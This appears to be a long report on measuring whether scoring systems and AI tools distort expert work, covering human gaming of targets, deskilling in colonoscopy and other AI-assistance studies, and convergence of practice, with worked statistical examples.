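In 2003, American guidelines called for antibiotics within four hours of admission for pneumonia, and insurers began to link hospitals' pay to this target. *Antibiotic Timing for CAP* (2004) describes a study of more than 18,000 Medicare patients with pneumonia that was part of the evidence on timing. But emergency doctors often do not yet know whether a coughing patient has pneumonia. The published score counted only patients who left hospital with that diagnosis, so it fell when a patient with pneumonia got antibiotics late, but not when a patient who turned out to have heart failure got them unnecessarily.

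*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared 518 patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first halves of 2003 and 2005. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Doctors admitted about 120 more people as pneumonia cases in the 2005 period, but the number who had the disease rose by only about 37. Mortality did not change significantly.

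The study has no comparison group, and a much larger study found no such problem. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) used a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with breathing complaints. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. The highest-scoring hospitals also had shorter waits for all patients, 38 minutes compared with 66 at the lowest-scoring hospitals, which is a real improvement.

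Both findings could be right. The national survey did not check whether diagnoses were correct and could not identify which hospitals were paid for their scores. It cites a study of a payment pilot in which high-scoring hospitals gave more antibiotics to patients with asthma or heart failure. Publishing scores may have done little harm by itself, and paying for them may have done more. The bodies that ran the measure extended the limit to six hours. They also left out patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, which deals directly with the doctor's problem.

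### Shifting risk elsewhere

The US limits truck drivers' working hours, and until December 2017 many drivers recorded them in paper logs that were easy to falsify. The government then required electronic logging devices, which record hours directly from the truck. The University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarizes a study by Scott, Balthrop and Miller of four million roadside inspections, which compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. After the rule, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours limits but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely.

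*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, explains why electronic logging might lead truck drivers to speed. Most of them earn more when they haul more, so a driver who can no longer work past the hours limit has a reason to drive faster. Before adjustment, weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among single-truck carriers and fell slightly among large ones. After adjusting for the amount of freight and the number of carriers, the article concludes that small carriers' crashes had not fallen and might have risen. Elking (2022) separately found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths.

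The trucking industry still disagrees about logging devices. In FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, the American Trucking Associations credits them with cutting hours violations by more than half. It argues that critics blame the devices for constraints that come from the hours rules. That distinction is fair, because the devices measure hours accurately. Among large carriers that installed them voluntarily, trucks with the devices had fewer crashes than trucks without them, though these carriers may differ from a driver who owns one truck. The lesson is to find out what experts will sacrifice to meet the target and to monitor that as well. In trucking it was safe speed, and the inspection records already contained data on speeding.

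### When software writes or scores the work

People seem to work differently for an AI evaluator. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote captions for either a human or ChatGPT to evaluate. Those with the AI evaluator wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, versus 229) in less time (85 seconds, versus 94). They may have believed that software gives higher scores for length but not for care, or they may have felt less nervous. The result also may not apply to clinical notes, where a careless sentence can harm somebody.

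In medicine, the larger change is that software now writes much of the record. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note, which determines what the insurer pays. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied 1,565 physicians and found that those who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more work units, with no rise in rejected claims. An analysis for American insurers, reported in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), attributed $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to hospitals' use of AI-enabled coding.

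In AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the hospitals' trade association replies that the notes have become more accurate and that older patients explain part of the rise. Each side has money at stake. An insurer was not present at the visit and normally checks a claim against the note, so the absence of rejected claims does not settle the matter.

### Comparing the record with an independent observation

The most direct check is to watch the work and compare it with what the expert wrote down. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) did this in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, using trained observers and audio recorders in two emergency departments for 180 consultations by nine physicians in training. Payment rules had long rewarded notes that covered many body systems. The typical note recorded questions about 14 systems, and the recordings supported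 five. Overall, observation confirmed 38.5% of the documented questions and 53.2% of the documented examinations.

Most of the unsupported entries mattered little to the patient. Among patients with an abdominal or urinary complaint, only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations. The physicians did the relevant work and filled in the rest, often with standard text from the record system. A scoring system that counts documented steps would give full marks for supported and unsupported entries alike.

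Rating the overall quality of a note is a weaker check. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes from 49 visits to Veterans Affairs clinics with video recordings. Nearly half of the notes contained something reviewers could not verify, yet the notes scored above 4 out of 5 on every quality measure except thoroughness. The notes also left out most of the issues patients raised, so a record can understate the work as well as overstate it.

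Observation is expensive, and people behave differently when they know its purpose. Berdahl and colleagues told the physicians they were studying how doctors use their time. Three of the original twelve withdrew their data after learning the real aim. AI scribes make part of the check cheaper because a recording already exists, but audio can confirm only what people said, so it cannot show that a doctor examined an abdomen.

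### Looking for scores bunched just above a cut-off

When a reward depends on reaching a fixed score, an analyst can look for gaming without observing anyone at work. Suppose a hospital pays a bonus for each month in which a clinician's conformity score reaches 80%. The analyst counts how many monthly scores fall at each value, then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out scores from 76 to 80, which gaming would affect most. The curve estimates what the counts would have been without the cut-off.

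| Score | Months expected from the curve | Months recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 77 | 56 | 44 | −12 |
| 78 | 58 | 34 | −24 |
| 79 | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| 80 | 62 | 146 | +84 |

Eighty months are missing below the cut-off, and 84 extra months appear at it. Both figures estimate how many months were moved over the cut-off, with some error, so the analyst averages them to get 82. The curve predicted 228 months with scores between 76 and 79, so clinicians moved about 36% of these near misses over the cut-off. Dee and colleagues used this method on the New York exams, with a more flexible curve.

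Scores can bunch at a threshold for two innocent reasons. A clinician with 20 patients a month can score 75% or 80% but nothing in between, so scores from small caseloads pile up at round numbers, and the analyst has to allow for which scores are possible. A clinician who is at 79% near the end of the month may also take more care with the last few patients. To distinguish this extra effort from gaming, the hospital can have outsiders re-score a sample of records from months that ended at exactly 80%. If many come out at 77% or 78%, somebody changed the record. Dee and colleagues had similar evidence from centrally graded exams for younger pupils in the same city, which showed no bunching.

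The method detects only gaming aimed at a threshold. If the hospital paid clinicians for each point or ranked them, clinicians could inflate every score a little and leave the curve smooth. A clinician who avoided difficult patients might also score well above 80 without causing any bunching.

### Checking whether outcomes move with the score

If a score rises while patients do no better, experts may be gaming it, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. The best-studied example is the American sepsis measure, SEP-1, which requires hospitals to complete a set of steps, including antibiotics and fluids, some within three hours and others within six. A patient's care fails the measure if any step is missing. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, introduced SEP-1 in 2015 and announced in 2023 that it would tie payment to the results.

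Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 studies, none of them randomized. Twelve compared patients whose care met the standard with patients whose care did not, and five of those twelve found fewer deaths when care met the standard. The strongest support came from data on about 246,000 Medicare patients. After researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, the death rate was 5.7 percentage points lower among those whose care met the standard.

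A difference of that size should have shown up when hospitals adopted the measure, but mostly it did not. Only one of five studies that compared deaths before and after adoption found a significant benefit, and that study did not adjust for the existing trend. One of the better studies covered 11 hospitals and 51,810 patients and found a difference of 0.1 points, with a range from about one point better to one point worse.

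The most likely reason for the conflict is that sepsis is harder to treat on schedule when it is harder to recognize. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) examined 590 adults with sepsis. According to CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, patients whose care failed the measure were older and had more other illnesses and more confusing symptoms. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, compliance no longer predicted survival. Supporters of SEP-1 can still argue that it has made hospitals more alert to sepsis, and that the before-and-after studies would miss any benefit that began while hospitals were preparing for it.

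For a buyer, this means comparing changes over time, or between sites that adopted the score at different dates, rather than high-scoring cases with low-scoring ones. The comparison should also cover everyone who might have received the treatment, because the bypass figures improved only among those who had the operation. A flat result does not prove gaming, since experts may have faithfully followed a norm that does not help.

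### Running an unannounced sample

The last check gives several experts the same case without telling them. In medicine, the case is usually a simulated patient, an actor trained to present a particular illness. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, describes simulated patients as a widely accepted reference method. Clinicians seldom detected them in the three studies that reported detection. Doctors cannot raise their scores by avoiding difficult patients, because the institution chooses the case, or by editing the note, because the actor reports what happened.

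Suppose a clinic's records say that doctors asked 95% of patients about past bleeding before prescribing an anticoagulant. The clinic sends in 100 actors posing as patients, and 70 report that the doctor asked. Chance could easily move that figure by about five points, but not by 25, so the records overstate how often doctors ask. This method can check doctors' questions and advice, but actors cannot fake an abnormal X-ray. A call centre can similarly make test calls, and can have people score a random selection of real calls by criteria that the software does not use.

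Staff should know that unannounced sampling happens, but not when. If an institution has promised not to punish experts for what monitoring finds, it should use the results to evaluate the score and should not identify individuals from a handful of visits.

### Better notes without better outcomes

The checks are most useful when a scoring system seems to improve only the records. At Penda Health in Kenya, red alerts fell and notes improved, but the trial did not establish that patients were healthier. Either the clinicians had learned to write better notes without giving better care, or care had improved too little for the trial to detect.

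The outcome figures cannot show whether the tool improved care or only the notes. If the tool cut the rate of treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%, it would spare one patient in 500. But in a trial with 5,000 patients in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 0.28 points, which is more than the 0.2-point improvement. The trial would therefore often show no gain, or even a loss, and the results would look much the same if the notes had improved and the care had not.

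Other evidence can separate the two explanations, because they predict different things:

| Check | If only the notes improved | If care improved slightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Observe a sample of visits** | Observers cannot confirm many of the added entries | Observers confirm them |
| **Switch the alerts off for a random few weeks** | The notes get worse and the observed care stays the same | Some of the better care persists or fades along with the notes |
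| **Look at laboratory results** | Prescriptions match the results no more often than before | Prescriptions match them more often |
| **Run a much larger trial** | Failures stay the same | Failures fall slightly |

Notes can also improve innocently while care stays the same. A clinician may always have examined the abdomen and only now write it down. That helps the next person who treats the patient, and it may be part of what AI scribes do, given how much the Veterans Affairs notes left out. Observation can separate this from gaming too, because the observer would have seen the examination both before and after the system arrived. An institution therefore needs to observe some visits before switching the system on.

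## Checking whether experts lose skill

Observing experts before a system goes live also gives a baseline for checking whether they can still do the work without it. Experienced people may lose skills by relying on the system (deskilling), and trainees who have had its help from the start may never gain those skills. Experts who are penalized whenever they deviate from standard procedure may stop asking whether it fits the case, and eventually become unable to tell.

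Nearly all the evidence concerns deskilling and trainees, and it comes from software that gives advice or answers. Applying it to systems that enforce a norm is an inference. A doctor whose hospital scores prescriptions afterwards still examines the patient and chooses the drug, which a doctor who is given the answer gets less practice doing. However, the scored doctor gets less practice recognizing exceptions.

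### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get cancer. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI was on some days and off others for a trial, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. The researchers compared the three months before the launch with the three months after it,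 leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the launch** | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| **After the launch, AI off** | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| **After the launch, AI on** | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall appeared at all four centres and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations, so the doctors may have missed mainly smaller growths.

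The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centres without AI, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

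Chance may have contributed too. The two centres with the highest rates before the launch, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, while the other two fell by less than 4. If luck had raised those two high rates, they would have fallen anyway.

These doubts also affect how to interpret the 25.3% detection rate with AI. The software seems to have raised detection by about 3 points compared with the days when it was off, but to have achieved nothing compared with the period before the launch. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have depressed the unaided results in other trials as well, which would make the software look better than it is. But if the waiting-list patients simply had fewer adenomas, the AI did help. The three percentages fit both explanations, and only data from centres without AI over the same winter could have shown which was right.

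van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable reading. Doctors who search less for growths may spend the attention on something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The letter's writers consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and asked for rigorous trials.

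### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began. This is the share of examinations in which each group found a growth of at least 5 mm:

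| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced group. Neither group's unaided rate clearly changed after AI. The estimate for the experienced doctors was compatible with an unaided rate between about 23% and 31%, so the study does not rule out a fall almost as large as the Polish one.

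The two studies also measured doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had lost some attentiveness rather than skill, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for the software to mark things. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when they had AI. Patients seen on days without AI are no better off if the cause is inattention, but the remedy would be different. An inattentive doctor needs regular days without the software more than retraining.

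The Norwegian results are harder to interpret for the less experienced doctors. By the last phase they had about 17 more months of practice than in the first, yet their detection rate had hardly changed after adjustment for the patients they saw. Either they learned little in that time or, as other research suggests, detection levels off after the first few hundred examinations.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) compares 4,712 matched examinations over three years at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The study was not randomized. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about these results, points out that the examinations without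 AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. But cancers are hard to overlook, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start. Either way, a hospital that checks only the overall detection rate could miss a decline in finding the growths that matter most.

### Randomized experiments on losing AI help

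Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but so far they have mostly tested simpler skills on people who are not experts. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three such experiments. In the largest, people who had passed an easy test worked through 11 fraction problems. About half of the participants had access to a chatbot that gave the answer on request. Everyone then solved three more problems alone. The analysis covered 585 people.

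| | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, largest experiment** | 71% | 77% |
| **Reading comprehension** | 76% | 89% |

People who had used AI for the reading task also skipped 8% of the later questions, compared with 1% for the others, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. In the large experiment on fractions, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

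An earlier experiment in the same series found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the comparison was biased. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed most of the weak participants from the group without AI (which fell from 163 to 120) but few from the AI group (191 to 185), where weak participants could ask the chatbot. A hospital could easily introduce the same bias by judging who is competent from results achieved with the system on.

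How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the large experiment, those who said they mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, although all the groups had done about equally well at the start.

These effects appeared within about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effects last until the next day. The comparison group had also just practised on 11 problems. The gap between the groups therefore combines any skill people lost with practice they missed, which makes the experiment at least as relevant to trainees as to experts.

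*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that participants' results while using AI overstated how well they later did alone, but the results of people who never asked for help understated it. A conformity score recorded with the alerts switched on therefore cannot also serve as a measure of skill.

### Who learns from the help and who leans on it

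Professionals who use AI do not always lose skill. The Signal, a newsletter, reports on a trial in which Autor and colleagues gave some of 133 American patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. On a later task without the tool, those who had used it outperformed the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Senior lawyers accounted for the gain, while juniors produced more good work and more poor work. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI group was twice as large as the other partly to meet Google's goals for acquiring users. Google therefore had an interest in the tool, though that does not explain the juniors' mixed results.

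Students can benefit too. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment with about 100 upper-level law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI early in a project helped the students even when they later had to work without it. Having some legal training already may have allowed them to learn from the AI's work.

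In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for this kind of split over several years among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Programmers who submit AI-written code tend to solve more problems on the first attempt and make fewer quick corrections.

Yao then analysed people who had reached the finals of two international contests that ban AI separately from those who had not. Among 5,283 non-finalists, a practice style one standard deviation closer to AI use was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. Among 1,407 finalists, there was no clear link. At the university contest, finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived did slightly better if their practice had shifted more towards the AI pattern.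 The difference was about 0.16 extra problems, on an average of 4.8, based on only 67 people.

Yao proposes that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that only the second group gets through qualifying rounds held without AI. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The inferred pattern does not measure AI use directly, and practice styles had begun to change before ChatGPT. The contrast between the two groups also weakens when Yao accounts for people who stopped practising. Even so, two trainees with identical records may have very different abilities, and a test without AI is the simplest way to find out whether they do.

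Trainees can also miss practice without choosing to. Yao cites research on robotic surgery, where trainees took part less because the senior surgeon at the console could operate without much help. Some forms of help may do less damage. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that Yao describes, school students who had used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on mathematics exams taken without it, while students whose AI tutor gave hints showed no such loss. A prescribing alert could likewise ask whether the doctor has checked the patient's bleeding risk instead of naming the drug.

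### What happened to pilots

Airlines have faced this problem for much longer, because autopilots took over most routine flying decades ago. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested airline pilots on landing approaches flown by hand, and those with little recent practice did worse. Budzyń and colleagues cite that study as an aviation parallel to their own.

Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, and found that thinking skills may be more fragile than hand skills. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments.

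This is the aviation evidence most relevant to the skill loss that enforcing standard procedure might cause, because noticing that an instrument is wrong is similar to noticing that a procedure does not fit the case. But it concerns automation that does the work, not a score that penalizes deviation.

In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, on the grounds that constant use of automatic systems does not reinforce manual skills. Casner's results suggest that pilots also need to practice navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer.

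### When lost skill matters

Some skills are safe to lose. Suppose a system improves each case by *g* when it is on, and the expert does worse by *d* than before when it is off. If the system is off in a share *u* of cases, the institution still comes out ahead when

*u* < *g* / (*g* + *d*)

With a gain of 5 when the system is on and a loss of 6 when it is off, it would have to be off in more than 45% of cases before it did more harm than good. If it is off 1% of the time, the lost skill has almost no effect on average. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators are cheap, reliable and always available.

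The formula is too optimistic when outages coincide with emergencies, because the unaided cases are then the hardest. It also covers only the expert's work when the system is off, although experts often have to notice when a running system is wrong. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that checking an AI's output depends on expertise that using AI may erode. Lovett adds that an employer can save money by hiring people trained elsewhere instead of training juniors, which works until too few employers train anyone. Lovett presents this shortage of training as a prediction, and accepts that the argument would change if AI became reliable enough to need no oversight.

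Constant availability is poor reassurance about skill loss when a system enforces a norm. Such a system makes mistakes while working as designed, in cases the norm does not fit, such as the patient with the uncoded eye bleed. If doctors stop looking for these cases, constant availability makes things worse, because they never have to decide for themselves.

### A procedure for monitoring skill

The weaknesses of the colonoscopy studies show what a hospital or airline would need to do to get a clearer answer.

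1. **Choose the skill and measure it independently of the score.** A colonoscopy unit should count large adenomas separately from tiny ones. An institution that enforces a norm should also measure how often experts spot a case that the norm does not fit.

2. **Measure unaided performance before the launch.** Three months may be too short to tell a good centre from a lucky one. The baseline should include trainees, whose normal rate of improvement is the figure to beat.

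3. **Keep a comparison group.** Launching the system at some sites later than at others provides one at little cost. In this invented example, detection falls by 6 points where the system is in use, but by 4 points where it is not, so the system explains only about 2 points of the fall:

| | Before the launch | After the launch, unaided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sites with the system** | 28% | 22% | −6 |
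| **Sites without it** | 28% | 24% | −4 |

4. **Schedule unaided sessions.** The Polish centres switched the AI off on certain days, and the Japanese hospital left it out of certain rooms. van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice of this kind and separate audits of work with and without AI. If the system clearly protects patients, the sessions can use simulators or archived scans with known answers.

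5. **Include cases where the norm is wrong.** Give experts a simulated case with a good reason to deviate, and ask what they would do and why. An expert who sees the reason but follows the norm anyway probably fears the consequences of overriding. One who does not see it may never have learned to look, or may have stopped looking, and the baseline will help to show which.

6. **Collect enough cases.** Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes about 820 unaided examinations before the launch and 820 after it. With a comparison group of the same size, it takes about 1,700 in each of the four cells of the table. One doctor with 100 examinations has a rate that chance alone typically moves by 4 or 5 points, so the results can support decisions about a department but rarely about a person.

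7. **Decide in advance what drop triggers action.** A fall half as large takes about four times as many cases to detect, so an institution that waits for certainty may wait for years. It can set two triggers instead. A small estimated drop, say 3 points, would add unaided practice, which is cheap even if the alarm is false. A larger one that chance does not easily explain would change the system, for example by showing the flag only after experts have recorded their own decision. For trainees, the trigger should be a failure to improve as fast as earlier trainees did.

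8. **Measure again after the remedy.** The Norwegian results suggest that unaided performance may recover once people stop relying on the software. A department whose results return to the baseline after a few months of regular unaided work probably does not need to retrain its staff, but it does need to keep the unaided sessions.

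## Checking whether practice becomes uniform

A conformity score rewards every expert for moving towards the same norm, so they can end up working in the same way even if they keep all their skills. Institutions often want this uniformity. But if the norm is wrong, uniform practice spreads the mistake to every client and leaves nobody using another method whose results might reveal it. The evidence on whether AI makes practice uniform comes mostly from tools that gave advice or did the work themselves, and none of the studies below tested a system that penalized experts for deviating.

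### Separating the cases from the practitioners

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors are becoming more alike in how they dose a drug. Doses vary because patients differ, because doctors have different habits, and because the same doctor treats similar patients differently on different days. An analyst can split the variance, a standard measure of spread, in the same way:

total variance = part due to cases + part due to practitioners + remainder

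The analyst predicts each dose from the information the doctor was given, such as the patient's weight, age and illness. The spread of those predictions is the variation due to cases. The analyst then averages the differences between actual and predicted doses for each doctor, which shows whose doses run high or low. The spread of those averages is the variation due to practitioners. A mixed-effects model, a standard statistical method, estimates all of this at once.

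The total alone can mislead. In this invented example, two hospitals start from the same position and introduce a score:

| | Due to cases | Due to doctors | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hospitals, before** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| **Hospital A, after** | 50 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| **Hospital B, after** | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

Total variation in dose fell by a fifth at both hospitals. Doctors at hospital A still fit the dose to the patient and now agree more on how to do it. Doctors at hospital B disagree as much as before and pay less attention to the differences between patients. To see whether practice is becoming uniform, a hospital should therefore mainly watch the variation due to doctors, but a fall in the variation due to cases is also a warning.

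Small caseloads make doctors look more different than they are. Suppose each doctor treats 100 patients a year and prescribes a drug to about 30% of them. Chance alone would give their rates a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, or a variance of 21. If the recorded standard deviation was 8 points before scoring began and 6 afterwards, the variances are 64 and 36. Subtracting the 21 due to chance leaves 43 and 15, which are standard deviations of 6.6 and 3.9 points. The real variation between doctors therefore fell by about 40%, compared with 25% in the raw figures.

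Some institutions will prefer to count how often two experts agree, which also needs a baseline. If two doctors each make the right yes-or-no decision in 80% of cases and their errors are unrelated, they agree in 68% of cases. If instead half the cases are so easy that both always get them right, and each is right in 60% of the rest, they agree in 76% of cases without having influenced each other. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes this point about AI models, whose agreement can look excessive if an analyst ignores how hard the questions were.

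### Why a fall can be good news

The difference in tonsil operations between Stowe and Waterbury did not help the children, and few people would miss variation of that kind. Whether a fall in variation is welcome depends on whose practice changed. Suppose two surgeons have equal caseloads, one with a complication rate of 4% and the other with 12%. If the weaker surgeon learns the other's method and both end at 4%, the difference disappears and the average falls from 8% to 4%. If both adopt a compromise and end at 8%, the difference also disappears, but the average stays the same. The hospital therefore needs to plot outcomes next to the part of the variation due to practitioners, and to look at the best and worst performers separately.

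Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, did this for 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The company gave workers an AI assistant at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet, across 3 million chats. The assistant suggested replies, which workers were free to ignore, and they followed 38% of them on average.

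The assistant's developers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. The norm it learned therefore reflected the company's best practice rather than its most common practice.

With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain in speed. They also resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but a pilot that chose workers at random gave similar results.

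The workers' language also became more similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between high-skill and low-skill workers' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the assistant and stayed level without it. For comparison, a skilled worker's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived scored 0.67. The less skilled workers changed their language more, so they seem to have moved towards the best workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because customers' topics also affect the wording.

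The weakest workers improved and customers did not suffer on average, so most of this is good news. But the best workers took up the suggestions as quickly as everyone else although they gained little from them, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply is easier than writing a better one. This is a concern because the company trains the assistant on their chats, and if they stop working out new solutions, later versions will have less to learn from. No such decline appeared during the study, but it covered only the first months of use.

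### When a recommendation drives experts apart

Giving experts the same recommendation does not always make their decisions more alike. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to each choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 written cases of sepsis. The doctors had no help with some cases, and with others they saw a summary of what other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation.

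The AI's advice shifted the doctors' fluid doses by about 90 ml an hour on average, and adding an explanation made no clear difference. The doctors' doses became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than what unaided doctors gave, and more varied when it was higher.

The experiment does not explain the pattern, but arithmetic shows how advice can widen differences. Suppose ten doctors would all give 100 units and software recommends 200. If only five follow the advice, the two groups will differ by 100 units. A low recommendation has less room to separate them, because doses cannot go below zero. Variation can therefore rise in the first months of a new norm simply because half the staff have adopted it. Such a rise would not show that the norm had failed or that practice was healthily diverse.

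Nobody knew the correct dose for these patients. The experiment shows only that advice can change the spread, so a designer cannot assume that the spread will shrink.

### Uniform wording and uniform decisions

Experts who use the same AI tool may start to sound alike while still making different decisions. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this pattern in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, a period that includes the arrival of AI coding assistants.

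Burtch measured how similar programs were in two ways. One compared their literal text, such as variable names. The other used a model that places programs close together when they do similar things, even if the wording differs. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the text grew steadily more alike, but the approaches to the problem did not clearly become more similar. The most striking convergence was in the random seed, a setting where any number will do. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a seed used 42, a joke from a comic novel that had long been popular with programmers.

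Variable names and data-loading code converged, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch attributes this to people making the choices they care about and leaving the rest to the assistant. A contestant tells the assistant which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables.

This result may not hold in a workplace. Kaggle rewards people for finding something their rivals missed, while a conformity score rewards them for following standard procedure. Experts who also let the software choose their method may converge in method as well. Contests with more signs of AI-written code had slightly more similar approaches, which is weak evidence of this.

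Essays show the same unevenness. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. Quality rose, and the essays became more varied in the perspectives they considered, but they lost 70% to 78% of their variance in cohesion, the way they link one point to the next. Depth of argument became more varied under more specific instructions and less varied under the others. Losing variety in cohesion is probably a gain if it means fewer disjointed essays. Because students did not do the rewriting and another language model measured the features, the results are weak evidence of how students would use such a tool.

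Convergence also depends on which software people use. Before AI agents could do such work, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, and compared their analyses with those of 20 human teams. They scored pairs of analyses from 0 to 1 by how many method choices the two had in common.

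| | Typical similarity between two analyses | Runs or teams that used one particular set of 13 countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Human teams** | 0.45 | 25% |
| **Claude Code** | 0.45 | 50% |
| **Codex** | 0.70 | 30% |

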